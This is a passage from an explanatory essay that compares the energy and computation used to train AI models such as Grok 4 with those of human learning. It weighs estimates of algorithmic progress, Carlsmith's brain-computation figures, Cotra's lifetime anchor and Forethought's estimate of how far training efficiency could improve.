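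Gundlach and colleagues' Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and their estimate for 2023 extrapolates from those models across several orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. They didn't test the effects of data or later training stages themselves, and their account stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Their finding of slow progress in small models is more reliable, because they measured most of that progress directly.

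### Learning from a larger model

Some of the fastest savings come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of BERT's training computation.

Whether distillation saves energy depends on whether the larger model's training counts. Markovic and colleagues estimate that training BERT took about 1,000 kWh, 3% of which is about 30 kWh. Anyone who already has BERT can get nearly the same ability with 30 kWh, but someone starting with neither model needs about 1,030 kWh. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason, while MIRI includes them because a developer trying to catch up can use whatever models exist.

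Including distilled models in the comparison seems reasonable, since the human total also leaves out the energy teachers used for their own learning. But if training takes less energy because of distillation, that is only weak evidence that machines can learn more efficiently from the world, just as a student's quick grasp of calculus doesn't show how long it took to invent. Distillation also can't explain how the first model reaches a new level of ability, so it helps other models catch up more than it advances the frontier.

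### Closing a gap of 89,000

If the energy needed for Grok 4's ability falls at a constant rate, the time until it has fallen 89,000-fold, to the reference human's 3.5 MWh, is:

**years = log(89,000) ÷ log(yearly improvement)**

The yearly improvement is the algorithmic rate multiplied by the rate at which chips become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, a factor of 1.4. Efficiency rose more slowly between the two chips in the GPT-2 comparison, by about 1.2-fold a year between their release dates, so 1.4 may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026 gives 1.49, but that figure is for performance per dollar, which can rise without any saving in energy.

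| Basis for the rate | Fall in computation per year | Fall in energy per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 1.5- to 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold, measured directly | 15 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues' 2025 study | 6-fold | 8.4-fold | 5 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 14-fold | 4 |
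| MIRI's highest estimate | 60-fold | 84-fold | Under 3 |

The time needed to close the gap also depends on which model is the starting point. If GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, matched it with a fifth of the computation on equally efficient chips, its training used about 18,000 times the energy a human uses to learn, compared with 89,000 times for Grok 4. If that ratio fell 4.2-fold a year, the gap would close in about seven years.

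Both the eight-year and the three-year figures assume that past rates of improvement will continue, and they may not. The threefold rate comes from a period in which developers switched to Transformers and trained ever larger models, and nobody knows whether they will find another change as large. The 60-fold rate comes from about two years of data, when reasoning training was new and developers could learn from a rapidly improving set of larger models. To close the gap at that rate, developers would have to sustain it for a single fixed ability for longer than the period MIRI measured. In Go, KataGo cut the computation needed by about 50-fold, but nobody has shown that developers can make savings of that size repeatedly. Learning may also require some minimum amount of computation.

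Even if the gap for Grok 4's ability closed on schedule, the newest models would probably still use far more energy than a brain. Developers have mostly used better methods to train more capable models rather than to save energy. While the energy needed to match GPT-2 fell to 31 kWh, the energy used for the largest known training run rose to 310 GWh, about 46,000 times what GPT-2 originally took. If energy per frontier run kept tripling every year, which is close to its recent rate, a single run eight years later would use about 2,000 TWh, nearly half the electricity the United States uses in a year, so this trend can't continue for long either.

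## Using the human lifetime to estimate how far AI algorithms can improve

Some researchers use the human brain to estimate how much further the computation needed for training can fall, which past rates of improvement don't show. A person learns with a finite amount of computation, so if a training run needs more than that to reach the same ability, a more efficient way to learn must exist.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a detailed estimate of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. They considered a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research with a fixed amount of computing power, and put the room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The first 2 to 6 would bring AI training up to the efficiency of human learning, and the other 4 to 10 would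 take it beyond that.

### How much computation a brain does

The estimate starts from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

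He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce the brain's abilities. According to figures Cotra takes from his work, a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal crosses each one 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If modelling each signal took 1 to 100 operations, the total would be 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, very close to his plausible range.

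Another method takes a part of the brain that computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also derives an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 W can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

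Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how much computation would be enough, and a more efficient program might do the same tasks with less. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on any of this.

Multiplying his central figure by the length of an upbringing gives the lifetime anchor:

**10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

The calculations below use a period of a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to match the published estimates. The brain uses 5.6 MWh in that time, compared with 3.5 MWh over the reference human's 20 years.

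By this measure, pretraining the 32B Olmo 3 model took slightly more computation than 32 years of human learning, and training GPT-3 took about a third as much.

### The gap between AI and human learning

Forethought compares the lifetime anchor with a future AI system that could automate AI research. It defines this as a system that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that training this system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. Human learning would then be 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) as efficient as the system's training.

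This also assumes that the trained system does as much useful research per operation as a human brain, which fits the definition. If the company ran the system on 10²¹ FLOP per second, it would have the equivalent of a million brains. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that would be enough to run about 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times human speed.

Forethought calls this a toy calculation and widens the result to 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. But Carlsmith's plausible range is enough to produce that whole spread, since 10¹³ FLOP per second gives a lifetime total of 10²² FLOP and 10¹⁷ gives 10²⁶. The spread therefore doesn't allow for error in the training figure of 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a guess. If developers reached the same ability with 10²⁷ FLOP, the central estimate of the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude.

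### Splitting the energy gap for Grok 4

The same method shows how much of Grok 4's energy gap could be due to algorithms. Its training used about 55,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in a billion seconds. That ratio is the product of a gap in operations and a gap in energy per operation:

**55,000 ≈ 500 × 110**

Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime anchor. By Carlsmith's central estimate, each operation used about 110 times as much energy as its equivalent in the brain.

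Better algorithms and data can reduce only the factor of 500. If they eliminated it, training would take about 620 MWh on the same hardware, which is still 110 times what the brain uses. (For the reference human's 20 years, the split is roughly 800 × 110, which gives the familiar ratio of 89,000.)

Carlsmith's range changes the split completely:

| FLOP per second to match a brain | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Grok 4's operations as a multiple | Grok 4's energy per operation as a multiple |
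|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 110 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 | 11,000 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 | 110 million |

If the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, the chips are already about as efficient as the brain, and nearly the whole energy gap comes from the learning algorithm. If it performs 10¹⁷, nearly all of the gap comes from hardware, and better algorithms could cut the energy used only by a factor of five before they matched human learning. Carlsmith thinks a figure above 5 × 10¹⁷ is less likely but doesn't rule it out. In that case, Grok 4 took fewer operations to train than the brain performs while learning.

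Measuring the brain's energy use more precisely wouldn't show which row is right, because every row has the same total. Uncertainty about Grok 4 matters much less. If its chips performed only 3 × 10²⁶ operations with the same energy, the split would be about 300 × 190.

### Earlier forecasts from the brain

Researchers first used the brain's computing power to predict when AI would be developed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI didn't follow.

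Moravec's comparison covered the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which also produced the evolution anchor, included training. She didn't expect AI to learn as efficiently as a person, so she set her median for the lifetime anchor at about 1,000 times the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary.

One of Cotra's reasons was that AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, had 10,000. She also relied on a colleague's brief comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts. The technology tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy it took to run, but 1,000 to 100,000 times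 worse in what it took to make. Cotra thought learning was more like making something than running it.

Even with the thousandfold allowance, the anchor implied a substantial chance that a company could have trained transformative AI by 2019 with less computation than AlphaStar, whose training cost about $1 million, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Cotra counted this heavily against the anchor, since rich companies would surely have spent that much if doing so would have produced transformative AI. She ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to amounts up to 10²⁷.

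Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Ajeya Cotra's forecast gives the lifetime anchor a final median of about 10²⁸ FLOP and a weight of 5%. Most of the other anchors required far more computation, so her overall dates were much later than this anchor alone would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

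Cotra also assumed much less room for improvement than Forethought does. For the lifetime anchor, she expected better algorithms to cut the computation needed by a factor of only 100 by 2100, from 10²⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Training an AI would then still take 100 times as much computation as a person uses to learn.

Algorithmic progress turned out to be the weakest part of her forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while a later estimate put the gain at 200%. Her figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, and she had said she did very little research on this part. Underestimating the speed of progress doesn't prove that her 100-fold limit was wrong, but she had little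 evidence for the limit either.

### Training runs that exceed the anchor

Google's language model PaLM passed the lifetime anchor in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4's training used about 20 times the anchor. If PaLM had learned as efficiently as people do, and Carlsmith's central estimate is right, it should have had all the abilities of an educated adult. It didn't, so the simplest version of the anchor was wrong as a forecast.

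Cotra's thousandfold allowance is harder to judge because it comes to 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, and nobody has published the computation used for the frontier models of 2026. In 2020 the anchor was one candidate estimate of how much computation AI would need. Now that training runs exceed it, Forethought uses it to estimate how much computation better algorithms could save.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected such comparisons altogether. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines an exchange in about 2006 with someone who has added up all the computation used by evolution. He replies that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so the total for one can't predict the total for the other. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 W, the power a brain runs on, and he sees no better reason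 to draw that conclusion from a count of operations.

This is a good objection to using the anchor to predict dates. It matters less for estimating how far algorithms can improve, which requires only one example of efficient learning, not a forecast of when engineers will match it. But the example is partly hypothetical when measured in operations, because nobody has reproduced a brain's learning on a computer with 10²⁴ FLOP. Although a brain learns with 5.6 MWh, we don't know how much of that efficiency an ordinary chip could achieve.

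Yudkowsky thinks AI algorithms have plenty of room to improve, and he is confident that a mind as capable as a human's could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can do billions of steps a second one after another, and some problems take far fewer total steps that way. Chips also calculate exactly, while a brain needs many noisy synapses to get a precise answer.

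### Beyond the efficiency of the brain

Forethought agrees that human learning isn't the limit. It lists seven ways a learner could do better and guesses how much each would help.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a network as large as the brain | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better material | 3- to 300-fold |
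| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3- to 10-fold |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

The physical constraints include slow signals between distant parts of the brain. A synapse can also respond only to nearby activity, whereas AI training can adjust every parameter according to the final error. For human variation, Forethought assumes that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning is equivalent to a gain of about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would correspond to ten times the computation. The gain from coordination comes from AI systems exchanging their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words.

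Multiplying the low guesses together gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

The largest item depends on the Chinchilla rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if we count one per second. By this rule, the brain has far too little data for its size, and a smaller network trained on more data could perform equally well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

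Taken literally, this implies that a model could match a human brain with about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is somewhere in the middle of that range. Karpathy's run in January 2026 used slightly more and produced a model about as good as GPT-2. The rule therefore badly underestimates what a brain learns from its data. Forethought acknowledges that the best balance may be completely different for a brain than for Chinchilla. Without this item, multiplying the low guesses gives about 3 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 9.

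Much of the rest also depends on data. The first three items in the table account for about half of the low estimate and more than half of the high one, on a logarithmic scale. One reader objected that recent progress came partly from using up the text on the internet, and that AI researchers can't find a second internet's worth. Davidson agreed that this was among the model's biggest weaknesses, but replied that web text is a poor way to teach many practical skills, so AI systems might do much better by writing material for the skills that most need work. Producing that material would also take energy.

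### Better models or cheaper training

Forethought's extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude describe how much better a model could become with the same training computation. Energy savings depend on how much less computation could train an equally able model, which this range doesn't describe.

Forethought says that the limits on reducing training compute could be much tighter than the limits on improving models. Reducing a 10²⁸-FLOP training run by 16 orders of magnitude, the top of the range, would leave 10¹² FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses that much to process five tokens, and it is far too little to train an AI researcher.

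The first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude can be read as a possible saving, because humans attain the ability with the brain's computation. For energy, this part of the estimate is much more useful than the rest.

### Objections to the numbers

In a public exchange with Davidson, Adam Scholl objected that the paper was far more elaborate than its evidence justified. He asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. He argued that known physical limits hardly constrain the number, and that readers might mistake the equations and simulations for evidence about it.

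Davidson replied that the model is simple and that the paper repeatedly warns readers not to trust its exact numbers. But he accepted much of the criticism. He had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess how large each would be, and had others review the results. He called the guess Scholl picked out "especially ungrounded", because it covered every improvement nobody had thought of. He said the true uncertainty was probably wider than the paper's range, and he added warnings to the text.

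Davidson still thought the exercise was informative, because it could have turned up no large improvements on the brain but turned up several. This is a fair argument that the brain isn't the limit, but it gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 10 orders of magnitude to one of 7 or 13.

Lukas Finnveden argued that the upper end should be higher. The cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so he didn't find it absurd that arbitrarily advanced technology could bring an improvement of 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought had noted that the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's ability rose only about 100-fold in three years, and that it knew of no much larger gains. Finnveden pointed out that this measures efficiency gains at a fixed ability, where he expected less room for improvement. Davidson agreed that this made the comparison weaker evidence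 against a high limit.

### What the gap is evidence of

Steven Byrnes doubts that language-model algorithms have improved as fast as others claim, but he thinks the brain shows that a much better learning algorithm exists. He compares AI training with learning during one lifetime, and he also multiplies Carlsmith's estimate by a billion seconds. He thinks slow progress so far isn't evidence against a large gap between current algorithms and the brain's, because researchers have been refining one kind of algorithm and haven't found the kind the brain uses.

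Byrnes isn't much concerned with energy. He points out that even if a computer running a brain-like algorithm drew 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. Drawing that much power, about 200 kW, would cost $16 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so whether the electricity costs less than the minimum wage depends on local prices and wages.

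Others credit the structure that people inherit, which would make 10²⁴ FLOP too low for a learner that starts from nothing. Algorithms would still have room to improve, because once engineers found a better starting point, they could give it to every new model. Cotra notes that finding it might take trial and error, or that each model might need some extra learning at the start to catch up.

Byrnes and those who emphasize inheritance therefore disagree mainly about what engineers should look for. If he is right, most of the saving would come from a general method of learning. If inheritance matters more, much of it might come from many specific pieces of knowledge about objects, people and language, which could take much longer to find.

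Designers of brain-like chips attribute the energy gap to hardware. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range they would be mostly right, since the energy used per operation would account for a factor of 11,000. They may be partly right even at his central estimate, because Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and he warns that real machines often don't. He cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synapse strengths and had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every step.

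An algorithm like the brain's might therefore keep ordinary chips waiting for data most of the time. Cutting the number of operations 500-fold would then cut energy use by less than 500-fold.

Hardware could also, in principle, become more energy-efficient than the brain. Davidson estimates that physics would allow about 600,000 times as many operations per joule as the brain performs, even without designs that avoid erasing information. Yudkowsky similarly estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit.

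### When the abilities aren't equal

The human and the AI have not learned the same thing, although all these ratios are calculated as if they had. Frontier models of 2026 know far more than any person and have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, but they still need many more examples than a person to learn something new. These differences push the estimate of headroom in opposite directions.

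A model's broad knowledge leaves less room for AI algorithms to improve. Suppose that becoming a specialist takes ten years of a brain's computation, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4's training used about as much computation as training 1,600 human specialists. If it had learned that many specialisms as well as human specialists do, it would have been about as efficient as they were, and better algorithms might save little computation. Nobody has counted how many it mastered. Fields also overlap, so a person who had already learned several would need less time for the next.

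Very few people could have proved the theorems however long they studied, so the human total should arguably include many people's learning, as it might for a Go champion. But the training total doesn't include the computation a model uses while it searches for a proof.

Models need more examples than people do, which makes the room for improvement larger. At the reading speed Cotra assumes, a person would need about 12,000 lifetimes of 32 years to read the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3. A model can pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, but this doesn't change its parameters, and lasting changes usually take many more examples. AI that automates research would have to learn from experiments that no one has done. If current models can't yet do this as well as people, the factor of 500 compares a person who has learned this ability with a model that hasn't fully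 learned it. Reaching human ability with current methods would take more computation than Grok 4 used, and it might not be possible.

A model that learns from fewer examples doesn't necessarily use less computation, though. A person reads about three tokens a second by Cotra's measure, and the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations in that second. Training a trillion-parameter model on three tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹³ operations, about 55 times fewer. The brain appears to learn from less experience partly by doing more computation on each moment of it. A model that needed 12,000 times less text, but did 55 times as much computation on each token, would use only about 220 times less computation overall.

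Developers also accept extra training to make models that take less computation to run. A larger model could reach the same ability with less training, but it would need more computation for each answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Some of the gap in training is therefore due to this choice rather than a worse algorithm.

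Go comes closest to comparing a human and an AI with matched abilities, and there the AI already needs fewer operations. KataGo's first main run used about 15 times as much energy as a serious student's brain uses in five years of study. If its chips were as efficient as the same type was in GPT-3's training, KataGo performed about 10²¹ FLOP. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the student's brain performed about 5 × 10²², or 50 times as many, yet KataGo became the stronger player. KataGo used more energy overall because its hardware used more than 700 times as much per operation. This comparison favors KataGo, because most of the student's brain was doing things other than Go, such as seeing the board and sitting upright. If only a fiftieth of the brain's computation went to Go, the two would have needed about the same number of operations.
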